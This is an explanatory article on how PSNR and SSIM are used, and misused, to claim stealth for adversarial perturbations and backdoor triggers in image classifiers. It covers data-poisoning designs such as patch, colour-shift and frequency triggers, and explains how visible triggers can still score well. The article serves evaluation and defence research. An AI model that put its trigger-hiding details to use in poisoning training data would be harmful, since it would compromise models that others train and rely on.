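# PSNR and SSIM as Measures of Stealth for Adversarial and Backdoor Images

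## What are PSNR and SSIM meant to show in attack research?

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and the structural similarity index (SSIM) measure how closely an altered image matches its original. PSNR expresses the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a closer match. SSIM averages local comparisons of brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 when the two images are identical. Both come from image processing, where engineers use them to measure how much compression or transmission has degraded a picture. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers use them to assess stealth. They reason that people will not notice a small alteration, so they treat a high score as evidence that the attack is stealthy. How well this reasoning holds depends on the attack and on whom it has to get past.

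### Adversarial examples and backdoors

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters at test time, without changing the model, so that a normally trained model gives a wrong output or one the attacker chooses. For example, an attacker might start with a photograph of a cat that a classifier labels correctly, and shift each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 in a pattern computed to mislead the model. The classifier now outputs "dog", although a person still sees the same cat. The difference between the original and altered photographs is the perturbation, and the limit of 8 out of 255 is the perturbation budget, usually written as epsilon.

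A backdoor does require tampering, because it is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training. The behaviour appears only when the input carries a trigger, which is a particular pattern or transformation. The earliest design, BadNets, uses a small patch. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, using a white square three pixels wide in the bottom right corner. They stamped the square on a tenth of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, relabelled those images as one target class, and trained a classifier on the mixture. The classifier then assigned the target label to 97.3% of images that carried the square, a share known as the attack success rate (ASR). Classifiers trained on clean data gave the target label to about 10% of such images, which is the rate expected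 by chance with ten classes.

Defenders can inspect an adversarial example only when it reaches the model. When a backdoor works through poisoned data, they can also inspect the altered images earlier, because a curator or a filtering program may find them in the training set.

### Four meanings of "stealthy"

In the simplest sense, an attack is stealthy if a viewer who has both the original and the altered image cannot find the difference. Viewers normally have the original in laboratory comparisons but less often in practice, though a defender who downloads a copy of a public dataset could check it against a trusted release.

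An altered image may instead look natural on its own. *Color Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) separates invisible triggers, which keep the pixel differences small, from natural triggers such as a reflection, an Instagram filter or a weather effect. A natural trigger need not keep the image close to its original, as long as the result passes for an ordinary photograph. The paper's own trigger shifts the colour of every pixel by the same amount, a change it describes as "imperceptible to the defender who has no knowledge of the original image". In its threat model, a malicious supplier gives away or sells a poisoned dataset, and only the supplier has the original images, not the developer who trains on the dataset.

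Stealth can also mean that an automated detector misses the attack. Detectors look for traces in the model's predictions, internal activations or parameters. STRIP, for example, checks a suspect input without needing the original image. It superimposes other images on the input and flags the input if the prediction hardly changes, since a strong trigger tends to keep controlling the prediction after the mixing.

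Finally, a backdoor can be stealthy in that it leaves the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged, so that a user who tests the model on clean images finds nothing wrong. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, a backdoor attack on all 1,000 classes of the ImageNet-1K photograph collection, measured 69.71% accuracy for a clean classifier and averages between 69.66% and 69.72% for backdoored ones. No altered image takes part in that test, so there is no pair of pictures for PSNR or SSIM to compare. (For adversarial examples the question does not arise, because the model is the same as before.)

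PSNR and SSIM are full-reference metrics, which means they require the original image. They therefore suit a side-by-side comparison of the original and altered images, though they may not weigh the differences as a human viewer would. High scores can also indirectly support a claim that an image looks natural, since an altered image that viewers cannot distinguish from an ordinary photograph side by side will also look ordinary by itself. However, an image can look natural and still score poorly, because a plausible reflection can change many pixel values substantially. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in Frequency Domain* (Yue, Lv and colleagues, 2023) reports 16.59 dB PSNR and 0.7701 SSIM for Refool, a reflection trigger designed to look natural. Both scores were the lowest among the four attacks compared.

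The link is even weaker for detectors, as results in *IU* illustrate. One detector, IBD-PSC, reached an AUROC of 0.27 when attackers had poisoned 0.16% of the training data and 0.75 when they had poisoned 0.39%. (AUROC measures how well a detector separates altered from clean inputs; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The poisoning rate does not affect the design of the trigger, so a triggered image can be identical in both cases, and have the same PSNR and SSIM, even though its chance of detection differs greatly.

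Authors often use "stealthiness" to mean both that humans can't see the trigger and that detectors miss the attack. Lin and colleagues define stealthiness as the imperceptibility of the trigger, which they measure with PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS (a distance between neural-network features, where lower means closer). After their detector tests, they conclude that the attack "maintains high stealthiness", this time referring to detectors. Yue and colleagues describe stealthiness as invisibility to humans, but later infer it from the failure of a detector that clusters a model's internal activations. Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2025) use the terms more clearly in *3S-Attack*, where their survey of earlier attacks distinguishes invisibility to defence methods from invisibility to humans.

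### Reporting a score and imposing one

In the simplest use, researchers compare the attacked images with their originals and report the average scores. Yin and colleagues do this for their own trigger and four earlier ones. They say that a high PSNR means the poisoned image closely resembles the original, "making the backdoor attack more stealthy". On CIFAR-10, their trigger averages 35.65 dB PSNR and 0.969 SSIM, better than the other four on both measures. The ranking of those four depends on the measure used. WaNet, which warps the image slightly, gets 29.95 dB and 0.773, while BppAttack, which coarsens the colours and adds dithering, gets 20.06 dB and 0.923. WaNet is almost 10 dB better on PSNR but clearly worse on SSIM, so we can't tell which of the two is stealthier without further evidence about viewers.

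Researchers can also use the scores earlier, to limit the search for a trigger. Jiang and colleagues set a minimum PSNR, a minimum SSIM and a maximum LPIPS, each averaged over the poisoned images. A candidate colour shift is penalised by how far it breaks a limit, and any candidate that meets all three limits ranks above any that does not, however effective the other is. When they dropped the limits, the search settled on colour shifts that made the pictures look less realistic, as they show with example images. This is fair evidence that the limits help, though it rests on their own reading of a few pictures. They also wanted the limits to keep the images natural, but the limits restrict how far the images differ from the originals.

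*IU* trains its trigger generator with a single PSNR threshold, *p*. The penalty is max(0, *p* − PSNR), so it is zero once an image reaches *p* decibels and grows with the shortfall below that. This penalty has 99% of the weight in the training objective, and attack success has the remaining 1%. Lin and colleagues used 30 dB as the standard setting and tried others from 26 to 34 dB, a range they chose because most earlier invisible backdoor attacks had scored within it. The threshold is therefore based on what earlier attacks had achieved, not on any measurement of what people can see. ASR fell as they raised the threshold, as one would expect.

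An automatic score is nearly indispensable here because the penalty has to be computed for every image and class while the generator trains, which no panel of viewers could do. PSNR takes little compute and gives the same result every time. Within one attack, it also agrees with other metrics. As PSNR rose from 26 to 34 dB, SSIM and LPIPS improved at every step. Similarly, when Yue and colleagues increased the strength of one fixed set of frequencies, PSNR fell from 25.03 to 23.23 dB and SSIM fell from 0.9122 to 0.8911.

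Reporting a score adds little, however, once it has served as a limit. With the PSNR threshold at 30 dB, the *IU* triggers measured 30.00 dB, which shows that the training worked as intended. The unconstrained scores are more informative. At the 26 dB setting, the *IU* triggers had a PSNR of 26.42 dB, against 19.30 dB for Univ, an earlier attack whose triggers Lin and colleagues describe as "visibly intrusive". But Univ scored better on SSIM, with 0.8242 against 0.6943, and on LPIPS. *IU* beat Univ on all three scores only at settings of 30 dB and above.

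A paper can use the same score both to set the strength of an attack and as evidence that the attack is hidden. Yue and colleagues alter a few spatial frequencies, increasing the strength until SSIM drops below 0.9, then choose a strength that keeps it just above 0.9. They report an average SSIM of 0.9024 and a PSNR of 24.11 dB on CIFAR-10, "demonstrating that our trigger is well-hidden". The SSIM is close to 0.9 because they tuned the attack to that limit, so PSNR is the only one of the two scores they didn't set in advance.

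### A claim about automated systems

The inference is broadest in work on event cameras, which record changes in light at each pixel instead of full pictures. In *Flashy Backdoor*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2024) reasonably argue that datasets are too large for people to check by eye, and that manual inspection is slow and subjective. They therefore use measures including MSE (the mean squared error from which PSNR is calculated), SSIM and PSNR to compare altered data with the originals, "ensuring that the triggers are not easily detectable by automated systems".

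High PSNR and SSIM do not show that a program screening incoming data will miss the trigger. The program has no original to compare against, and it can look for any pattern, including ones that barely affect the average difference. Riaño and colleagues compared 116 clean samples with 116 poisoned ones, in which the trigger filled the whole first frame, and obtained a PSNR of 40.06 dB and an SSIM of 0.95. They also computed the entropy of individual frames, which measures how varied the values in a frame are. A frame that the trigger fills with a single value has an entropy of zero or close to it, and they report that such frames are easy to pick out.

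They regard frame-by-frame checking as impractical for large datasets, and the difference disappeared when they pooled all the frames. The objection about practicality seems weak, because the calculation is simple and a computer can repeat it over every frame without anyone looking at the result. Their data thus contain a trigger that has high similarity scores but that a simple automatic test can expose.

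### No agreed cut-off

If a high score is to stand for stealth, someone has to say how high. The same five papers give very different answers.

| Paper | Images | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Authors' description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 24.11 | 0.9024 | "well-hidden" |
| Lin and colleagues, 30 dB setting | ImageNet-1K | 30.00 | 0.8953 | "visually imperceptible" |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 35.65 | 0.969 | "imperceptible" |
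| Riaño and colleagues | event-camera data | 40.06 | 0.95 | "very good" (PSNR) |
| Abad and colleagues, Blend trigger | CIFAR-10 | not reported | 0.495 | "high" (SSIM) |

The papers set very different standards for stealth. The trigger that Yue and colleagues call well hidden has a PSNR of 24.11 dB, below the whole 26 to 34 dB range in *IU*. On ordinary images with 256 brightness levels, 24.11 dB corresponds to a typical difference of roughly 16 levels per pixel value. Riaño and colleagues treat anything above 40 dB as very good, and every setting in *IU* falls short of that. However, their threshold does not transfer directly to ordinary images, because PSNR depends on the maximum possible value and event-camera values are counts with no fixed maximum. The standard setting in *IU* would also narrowly fail the SSIM limit of 0.9 that Yue and colleagues impose.

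*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* uses the loosest standard. Abad and colleagues class three triggers as having high SSIM, meaning above 0.49. Two of them score about 0.94 on CIFAR-10. The third, Blend, which mixes a faint Hello Kitty picture into the image, scores 0.495 on CIFAR-10, 0.534 on CIFAR-100 and 0.751 on the larger images of TinyImageNet. Univ, at 0.8242, would also count as high by that standard, although Lin and colleagues thought its triggers were plainly visible.

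In the same appendix, Abad and colleagues call another set of triggers "consistently stealthy across all settings" although the triggers' SSIM lies between 0.156 and 0.274. They base this on LPIPS, which stays below 0.29 for these triggers, and they take 0.5 as the point above which people generally perceive a change. They say elsewhere in the paper that stealth was not the aim of these triggers, and little in their argument depends on the label. But a reader who sees the word "stealthy" in an abstract cannot tell from it which score the authors used or what threshold they set.

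## How are PSNR and SSIM computed, and what do the numbers mean?

A PSNR threshold such as 24, 30 or 40 dB converts exactly to a root-mean-square difference in pixel values, which shows how demanding the threshold is. SSIM has no such conversion, because the same change in pixel values can give a high SSIM in one part of an image and a low one in another.

### From pixel differences to decibels

An ordinary 8-bit image stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness), and a colour image has three such values per pixel. For N values, written x in the original and y in the altered image, the mean squared error (MSE) and PSNR are:

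MSE = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The "peak" in the name is the 255. Halving every difference divides the MSE by four, which adds about 6 dB to the PSNR because the scale is logarithmic. Identical images have an MSE of zero and an infinite PSNR.

Suppose an attack moves every value by exactly epsilon, up or down. Each squared difference is epsilon squared, so the MSE is too, and PSNR becomes 20 log₁₀(255/epsilon).

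| Budget (out of 255) | MSE | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 36.09 |
| 8 | 64 | 30.07 |
| 16 | 256 | 24.05 |

A perturbation within the budget cannot score below these PSNR values, and it scores higher if some pixel values change by less than the full amount. Dividing 255 by 10^(PSNR/20) gives the typical (root mean square) difference, which is about 2.6 levels at 40 dB and 8 at 30 dB. Lin and colleagues explored a range of 26 to 34 dB in *IU*, which corresponds to differences of roughly 13 levels down to 5.

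Published measurements follow this arithmetic closely. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2022) measured PSNR for several standard attacks on CIFAR-10 in *Multiple Perturbation Attack*. Two of the attacks could change each value by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which keeps PSNR at or above 30.46 dB. They scored 30.75 and 31.16 dB. Two others had an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, meaning that the square root of the summed squared changes could not exceed 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so any perturbation that reaches this limit has an MSE of 0.25/3,072 and a PSNR of 40.89 dB, whatever its pattern. Both attacks scored 40.89 dB. Tran and colleagues remark that PSNR is basically an ℓ2 measure.

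PSNR therefore restates the size of the perturbation. If a paper gives epsilon and the attack uses most of it, the reader can work out the PSNR to within a decibel or so, so the reported figure is hardly separate evidence of stealth. An ℓ2 limit also makes the score depend on image size. With half the limit on ImageNet photographs, the same two attacks scored 63.71 dB, about 23 dB more than on CIFAR-10. Halving the limit accounts for 6 dB of the difference. Most of the rest comes from spreading the permitted total over about fifty times as many values, at the usual input size of 224 × 224 pixels.

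PSNR is more informative when an attack has no epsilon, as with a warp or a learned trigger, or when its limit is in another unit, such as an ℓ1 limit, which caps the sum of the absolute changes. With an ℓ1 limit of 12 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attack could change 12 values in a CIFAR-10 image from 0 to 1, for a PSNR of 24.1 dB, or spread the change evenly over all 3,072 values, for 48.2 dB. The ℓ1 attacks that Tran and colleagues ran under this limit scored about 31 dB, so the changes were fairly concentrated, which a reader could not tell from the limit alone.

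PSNR depends on the average squared difference between the two images' pixel values, so shuffling the differences around the image leaves it the same. A small visible patch can therefore have the same PSNR as a faint haze over the whole picture.

### How SSIM compares two images

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) introduced SSIM in *Image Quality Assessment* because they thought MSE and PSNR were simple and mathematically convenient but matched perceived quality poorly. They assumed that human vision is highly adapted to picking out the structure of a scene, so a measure of lost structure should track perceived distortion better than a measure of raw error. They altered a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with an MSE of about 210 (a PSNR of 24.9 dB). The results looked very different, and their SSIM scores differed too: 0.69 for JPEG compression, 0.71 for blur, 0.77 for scattered black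 and white pixels, 0.92 for stretched contrast and 0.99 for a uniform change of brightness.

The calculation takes a small window at the same place in both images. It needs the mean value in each window (μ₁ and μ₂), the standard deviation in each (σ₁ and σ₂), and the covariance (σ₁₂), which measures how far the two sets of values rise and fall together. From these, Wang and colleagues define three terms:

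- Brightness: l = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)
- Contrast: c = (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)
- Structure: s = (σ₁₂ + C₃) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₃)

The constants keep the fractions stable where the image is very dark or very flat. For 8-bit images, C₁ = (0.01 × 255)² = 6.50 and C₂ = (0.03 × 255)² = 58.52, while C₃ is half of C₂. With that choice, the contrast and structure terms merge when multiplied, and the score for one window is:

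SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

The window is 11 × 11 pixels, with Gaussian weights (standard deviation 1.5 pixels) that are largest at the centre. It moves one pixel at a time, and the score for the whole image is the average over all positions. Wang and colleagues call this average the mean SSIM, though attack papers usually write SSIM. A window's score can be negative if the altered pattern is dark where the original is light and vice versa.

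SSIM is more closely related to MSE than its three terms suggest. Subtracting from 1 gives:

1 − l = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)

1 − c·s = (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

The numerator of the first fraction is the squared change in mean brightness, and the numerator of the second is the variance of the remaining pixel differences. They add up to the MSE within the window. SSIM thus divides local squared error by how bright and how varied the patch is.

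In *Understanding SSIM*, Nilsson and Akenine-Möller (2020) use this relationship to question whether SSIM models perception at all. They cite Dosselmann and Yang, who compared MSE with SSIM over a range of images and found R² values between 0.93 and 1, where 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly. The two scores do not always agree so closely. Wang and colleagues started from a noisy image with an MSE of 2,500 and an SSIM of 0.30, then searched for other images with exactly the same MSE. They found SSIMs as high as 0.93 and as low as −0.54, but only by searching deliberately for extremes. Increasing the strength of one attack on one set of images raises the error and leaves the underlying texture much the same. PSNR and SSIM then tend to fall together, as they did when Lin and colleagues and Yue and colleagues varied the strength of their triggers, and a good SSIM adds little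 information to a good PSNR.

### Three worked patches

The table shows the effect of the division in three single-window cases, each with a mean of 128 before the change. The noise is unrelated to any texture in the window, and it raises half the values by 8 and lowers the other half by 8, so the mean stays the same.

| Patch and change | PSNR (dB) | Brightness term | Contrast × structure | SSIM |
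|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grey, noise of ±8 | 30.07 | 1 | 0.478 | 0.48 |
| Texture with variance 2,500, noise of ±8 | 30.07 | 1 | 0.988 | 0.99 |
| Any texture, every value raised by 20 | 22.11 | 0.990 | 1 | 0.99 |

On the flat patch, the original has no variance and the altered version has a variance of 64. The covariance is zero, so SSIM is 58.52 / (64 + 58.52), or 0.48. On the textured patch, whose values typically lie about 50 levels from the mean, the noise raises the variance from 2,500 to 2,564. The covariance is 2,500, so SSIM is (5,000 + 58.52) / (5,064 + 58.52), or 0.99.

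This difference imitates visual masking, in which people find a faint disturbance harder to notice against busy detail, such as gravel or fur, than against a clear sky. PSNR is identical for the two patches, so SSIM has an advantage here. The difference also makes average SSIM depend on the images, so the same perturbation budget will tend to score lower on a dataset with many smooth backgrounds, even if the attack is equally strong.

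The exact score for the flat patch is less reliable than the direction of the effect. Because the patch has no texture, its score for a given amount of noise depends only on C₂. Wang and colleagues call the numbers behind their constants "somewhat arbitrary", although they found that SSIM's performance in their experiments hardly depended on them. The choice matters a great deal on a flat patch, where changing the number behind C₂ from 0.03 to 0.01 would lower the score for the same noise to 0.09.

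Raising every value by 20 changes the mean from 128 to 148 but does not change the variation, as long as no value is clipped at 255. Only the brightness term of SSIM drops, and only to 0.99. The shift's PSNR is 8 dB lower than that of the noise on the flat patch, but its SSIM is twice as high. WaNet and BppAttack also ranked in opposite orders by PSNR and SSIM in the comparison by Yin and colleagues.

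Wang and colleagues wanted this tolerance because a uniform shift destroys almost no information and a viewer can still make out everything in the scene. But they were measuring quality, and they note that a distortion can be clearly visible without being objectionable. Their contrast-stretched boat image has an SSIM of 0.92, yet they say its difference from the original is easy to see. An attacker who wants to escape detection in a side-by-side comparison needs a difference that viewers don't notice, not just one they find acceptable.

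The brightness term also depends on relative change. The same rise of 20 on a dark patch with a mean of 20 gives 0.80 instead of 0.99. Wang and colleagues connect this to Weber's law, under which the smallest noticeable change in brightness is roughly proportional to the background brightness.

Nilsson and Akenine-Möller reply that Weber's law describes a stimulus against its surroundings within one image, whereas SSIM compares two images. They also show that SSIM's luminance term is very sensitive to small changes near black. Changing mid-grey by 2 levels out of 255 leaves SSIM at almost exactly 1, but for the same change from pure black the formula gives 0.62. PSNR is 42.1 dB in both cases. They found both changes hard to see, though they relied on their own viewing and did not use a panel of observers. A faint perturbation in night scenes or black borders can therefore lower SSIM sharply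 even when it is hard to see.

### Choices that change a reported value

The formulas don't specify every detail of the code, so SSIM scores can vary between programs. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran 13 versions of SSIM with default settings on collections of distorted images that people had already rated. On one collection, TID2013, the rank correlation with the human ratings ranged from 0.605 to 0.755 depending only on the software (1 would mean that SSIM ranked the images in the same order as the viewers did). Even versions with matching descriptions can differ. The MATLAB and TensorFlow versions both use a Gaussian window with no resizing or padding, and their correlations were nearly equal on TID2013, but on another collection, LIVE, they were 0.848 and 0.925 respectively.

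For attacks that alter colour, the most important choice is how to handle colour when computing the scores. Wang and colleagues scored only the luminance of each picture. They found that including the other colour components made little difference on their compressed photographs, but warned against assuming this in general. Many different colours share one grey value, so converting to grey can hide a visible change. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller show three pairs of plainly different colours with an SSIM of about 0.99, and advise against using SSIM on colour images. Converting to grey can also inflate PSNR. If an attack shifts every blue value by 8 and leaves red and green alone, the PSNR over all three channels is 34.8 dB. The PSNR of the grey versions is 48.9 dB, because the usual conversion gives blue a weight of only 0.114.

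Using the wrong data range makes both scores wrong. Machine-learning code often stores pixel values between 0 and 1, and the peak in PSNR and the 255 in the SSIM constants must then be set to 1. Leaving them at 255 raises PSNR by 48 dB, which a careful reader will notice. The SSIM error is harder to spot. The constants far outweigh the other terms, and the noisy flat patch scores 0.99998 instead of 0.48. Zhang, in *Evaluation of SSIM*, warns that the original code accepts only grey images with values from 0 to 255, and that changing its default parameters gives results that do not match other researchers'. Tran and colleagues use the brightest value in the image as the PSNR peak, instead of a fixed maximum. They note that most pictures contain a white pixel, so the two usually agree, but for a picture whose brightest value is 128, PSNR would be 6 dB lower.

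Window shape and border handling matter most for small images. Among the SSIM versions that Venkataramanan and colleagues compared, FFmpeg moves an equally weighted 8 × 8 window four pixels at a time, while others use Gaussian weights and move one pixel at a time. Some pad the edges with zeros or a mirror image, and others use only positions where the whole window fits. On a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image, an 11 × 11 window fits in 484 positions. It overlaps a 3 × 3 square flush with the corner, like the BadNets trigger, in 9 of those positions, compared with 169 for the same square near the centre.

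Many programs shrink the image before computing SSIM because the right scale depends on the image's resolution and the viewing distance. The usage notes in the University of Waterloo's *The SSIM Index for Image Quality Assessment* recommend dividing the height or width in pixels by 256, rounding to a whole number F, and averaging blocks of F × F pixels if F is above 1. Venkataramanan and colleagues found that LIBVMAF and Scikit-Video, which shrink large images in a similar way, generally agreed best with human ratings, and they attribute this to the shrinking.

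Downsampling an image before computing SSIM can hide fine noise. If random noise of ±8 covers a flat patch, averaging 2 × 2 blocks cuts the noise variance from 64 to about 16 and raises SSIM from 0.48 to 0.79. If the +8s and −8s alternate in a checkerboard pattern, averaging removes them entirely and SSIM becomes 1. The Waterloo rule leaves CIFAR-10 images and 224-pixel ImageNet crops at full size, but would halve a 512-pixel image. To interpret an SSIM reported for large images, readers therefore need to know the scale at which it was computed.

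Rounding matters mainly at high PSNR and has a negligible effect around 30 dB. Attack code usually works with fractional pixel values, but an 8-bit file holds only whole numbers. The 63.71 dB on ImageNet corresponds to a typical difference of 0.17 levels. If every value changed by that amount, saving the image as an 8-bit file would erase the perturbation. Real perturbations are less even, so part of one might survive, but a score computed before rounding is for an image that can't be stored in an ordinary 8-bit file.

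Researchers must also decide how to average over a dataset. If an attack changes every pixel value by 4 levels in one image and by 16 in another, their PSNRs are 36.09 and 24.05 dB, which average to 30.07 dB. Averaging the two MSEs first and then converting to PSNR gives 26.80 dB. The average of the PSNRs is never lower than the PSNR of the average MSE, and the gap widens as the amount of alteration varies more between images. An unaltered image has infinite PSNR, so including one makes the average PSNR infinite unless the code caps or drops that value.

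The scores also depend on which images are averaged. Tran and colleagues included only images that the model had first classified correctly and on which the attack then succeeded. The same attack can also score differently on different models, even with the same dataset, perturbation limit and scoring method, because the perturbation depends on the model under attack. AutoAttack under the ℓ1 limit had a PSNR of 30.98 dB and an SSIM of 0.958 against one CIFAR-10 classifier, and 28.84 dB and 0.933 against another.

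## Why can a visible change score well, and an unnoticed one badly?

PSNR and SSIM compare two images position by position, then average over the whole picture. A small, glaring change can therefore score well, because the average includes all the untouched area. A picture shifted by a pixel or so can score badly even though it looks the same, because its pixels no longer line up with the original's. When an attack searches for a perturbation under one of these scores, it may find a change that the score undercounts.

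### A small patch in a large image

A trigger that changes a 4 × 4 square by 200 levels in every channel alters 16 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, so the MSE is 16 × 200² / 50,176 = 12.8 and the PSNR is 37.1 dB. Faint noise of ±8 over the whole image scores only 30.1 dB. The square would have to grow to about 9 × 9 pixels before its PSNR dropped that far. But on a 32 × 32 image, the same 4 × 4 square scores 20.2 dB, because it covers 1.6% of the picture instead of 0.03%.

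For any patch that changes a fraction f of the pixels by d levels:

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255/d) + 10 log₁₀(1/f)

The first term is never negative. For a 4 × 4 square in a 224 × 224 image, the second term is 35.0 dB, so PSNR is at least 35.0 dB even if the square changes from pure black to pure white.

Averaging dilutes the patch's effect on SSIM in much the same way. An 11 × 11 window fits into a 224 × 224 image in 45,796 positions, and at most 196 of them overlap the square. If SSIM fell to zero in all 196, the average would still be 0.996. A 32 × 32 image has only 484 positions, so the average could fall to about 0.60. If the square is in the corner of the smaller image, fewer windows overlap it, and the average stays at about 0.97 or above.

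Strong changes to a few scattered pixels can also score well. Tran and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, on CIFAR-10. Under an ℓ1 limit, which caps the total change, it altered a few pixels strongly. Under a limit on the largest change, it spread a faint perturbation over the whole image. From their own inspection of example pictures, they call the ℓ1 changes obvious to the naked eye. One example is a horse with a stray red pixel on its rear. The ℓ1 version still scored slightly better on both PSNR (30.98 dB against 30.75 dB) and SSIM (0.958 against 0.954). It scored worse on LPIPS, where lower is better (0.0117 against 0.0079).

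PSNR and SSIM rise when more of the image is untouched, which is partly justified because a viewer has more picture to search. Tran and colleagues found that sparse, intense changes were much less visible on the larger ImageNet photographs than on smaller images. But the scores can greatly overstate how well a small patch hides.

### Scoring window by window

One remedy is to score small regions separately and look at the worst. In *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared their own video trigger with five triggers from image attacks. Their version of BadNets puts a white 21 × 21 square in the top right corner of every frame, covering about 0.9% of it. They noticed that this conspicuous square got high PSNR and SSIM because most of the frame was unchanged, so they computed both scores in 28 × 28 windows.

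| Trigger | PSNR, average | PSNR, lowest window | SSIM, average | SSIM, lowest window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTtrojan (two frequencies in each frame) | 48.03 | 47.42 | 0.991 | 0.982 |
| Li and colleagues (frequencies across the clip) | 42.87 | 41.55 | 0.983 | 0.972 |
| BadNets (white square) | 97.16 | 36.31 | 0.987 | 0.173 |
| WaNet (warp) | 38.82 | 34.29 | 0.933 | 0.842 |
| SIG (wave pattern) | 29.17 | 28.72 | 0.715 | 0.515 |
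| Blend (faint picture) | 22.24 | 20.23 | 0.726 | 0.435 |

(The paper's main text and its appendix give the SIG and Blend values to opposite triggers. The table follows the main text.)

The white square has by far the highest average PSNR of the six and the second-highest average SSIM, but its lowest SSIM in any single window, 0.173, is the worst of the six. Li and colleagues describe the windows as sliding, but the BadNets numbers fit a grid of 64 separate windows with the square inside one of them, since 63 windows at 1 and one at 0.173 average 0.987.

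The average PSNR of 97.16 dB depends little on the trigger. An untouched window has an infinite PSNR, but the highest value in the paper is 98.13 dB, the PSNR for an MSE of 0.00001. The code presumably adds that constant to avoid dividing by zero, and a different constant would have changed the average.

The lowest PSNR is a less convincing remedy than the lowest SSIM, because the white square still scores higher than the warp, the wave pattern and the blended picture. Its 36.31 dB is also surprisingly high. The square fills 56% of its window, so at that PSNR its pixels would differ from the original by only about 5 levels, which seems too small a difference for a white square over ordinary video. Li and colleagues average each window's score over the test set, and clips whose corner was already white would have raised the figure.

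The method also requires windows that are not much larger than the local change they are meant to detect. A 28 × 28 window in which a single pixel changes by 200 still has a PSNR of 31.1 dB.

### The same error in different arrangements

Even without a patch, two perturbations with the same MSE can look very different. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, repeated the earlier boat test with a photograph of Einstein, which they distorted in six ways with MSEs between 306 and 313, or about 23.2 dB. SSIM separated the six versions widely:

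| Distortion | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Brightness shift | 0.987 |
| Contrast stretch | 0.928 |
| Scattered extreme pixels | 0.730 |
| Blur | 0.641 |
| JPEG compression | 0.580 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.576 |

They also isolated some of the properties that MSE ignores. In one demonstration, they added 20 to every pixel of a picture, then made a second version in which the sign of each 20 was random. Both versions have an MSE of 400 (a PSNR of 22.1 dB), but the first is merely brighter and has an SSIM of 0.982, while the second is covered in noise and has an SSIM of 0.403.

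The visibility of an error also depends on the picture under it. Wang and Bovik added noise to a photograph, then rearranged its pixels in order of brightness, moving the noise along with them. Every pixel kept its own error, so the MSE stayed the same. The rearranged picture looked much noisier because it no longer had any texture to mask the noise. They also added the same error image to two photographs. It did much less visible damage to the first, whose content it matched, than to the second.

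These cases are hand-picked, so they don't show how far the scores can go wrong in general. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, used a computer search to find out. Like the search in the original SSIM paper, theirs starts from a noisy photograph and looks for the images with the highest and lowest SSIM at a fixed MSE. They also searched for the highest and lowest MSE at a fixed SSIM. If viewers can easily tell which image in a pair is better, the fixed score has missed a visible difference.

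In the main example, the starting noise has an MSE of 1,024 (18.0 dB). With MSE fixed, one image looks very good and the other has lost many of the important structures in the scene. With SSIM fixed, both images have noticeable flaws, but in one of them the damage is concentrated in a few places where it is "extremely noticeable". This is the same problem as with patches, except that here an automatic search produced the damage.

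Wang and Simoncelli then tested five viewers, one of them an author, on 200 pairs made from ten photographs at ten noise levels. The viewers saw the original alongside each pair and chose the image of higher quality. When the starting MSE was 4 (42.1 dB), they could not tell the images apart and did no better than chance. At an MSE of 128 (27.1 dB), they consistently preferred the high-SSIM image to the low-SSIM image with the same MSE. When the two images had the same SSIM but different MSEs, the viewers disagreed about which was better. Wang and Simoncelli conclude that SSIM was the better model in this test, especially at high distortion.

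The result at 42 dB gives some support for using very high PSNR values as evidence that a change is invisible, since deliberately rearranging the error made no visible difference. It doesn't guarantee invisibility, because the search started from noise over the whole image and, as Wang and Simoncelli acknowledge, can stop before it reaches the true extreme. An MSE of 4 (about 42 dB) would also allow an attack to change five pixels of a 224 × 224 image by 200 levels each. Most of the backdoor triggers discussed so far score between about 20 and 36 dB, where the arrangement of the error can greatly affect how visible it is.

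Another limitation is that the search can produce highly unnatural images. Ma et al., in *Group MAD Competition*, compare 16 metrics without synthesising images. They instead select the most revealing pairs from 94,880 distorted versions of natural photographs.

### Colour changes that a grey copy hides

Many programs convert images to grey before computing SSIM, and changes in different colour channels can then cancel out. Suppose an attack raises every red value by 40, lowers every green value by 20 and leaves blue unchanged, giving the picture a reddish tint. The usual conversion gives red a weight of 0.299 and green a weight of 0.587, so the grey value rises by only 0.2 of a level. SSIM on the grey copies is therefore practically 1, while PSNR over the three colour channels is 19.9 dB.

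Computing SSIM on each channel separately still gives the tinted image a high score. If each channel has a mean of 128 and no value is clipped, red scores 0.964, green 0.986 and blue 1, for an average of 0.98. The tint lowers SSIM only slightly, as the uniform shift did in the worked patches. SSIM is therefore a lenient test of the colour shift in *Color Backdoor*, whether or not the channels are scored separately, while PSNR is a strict one.

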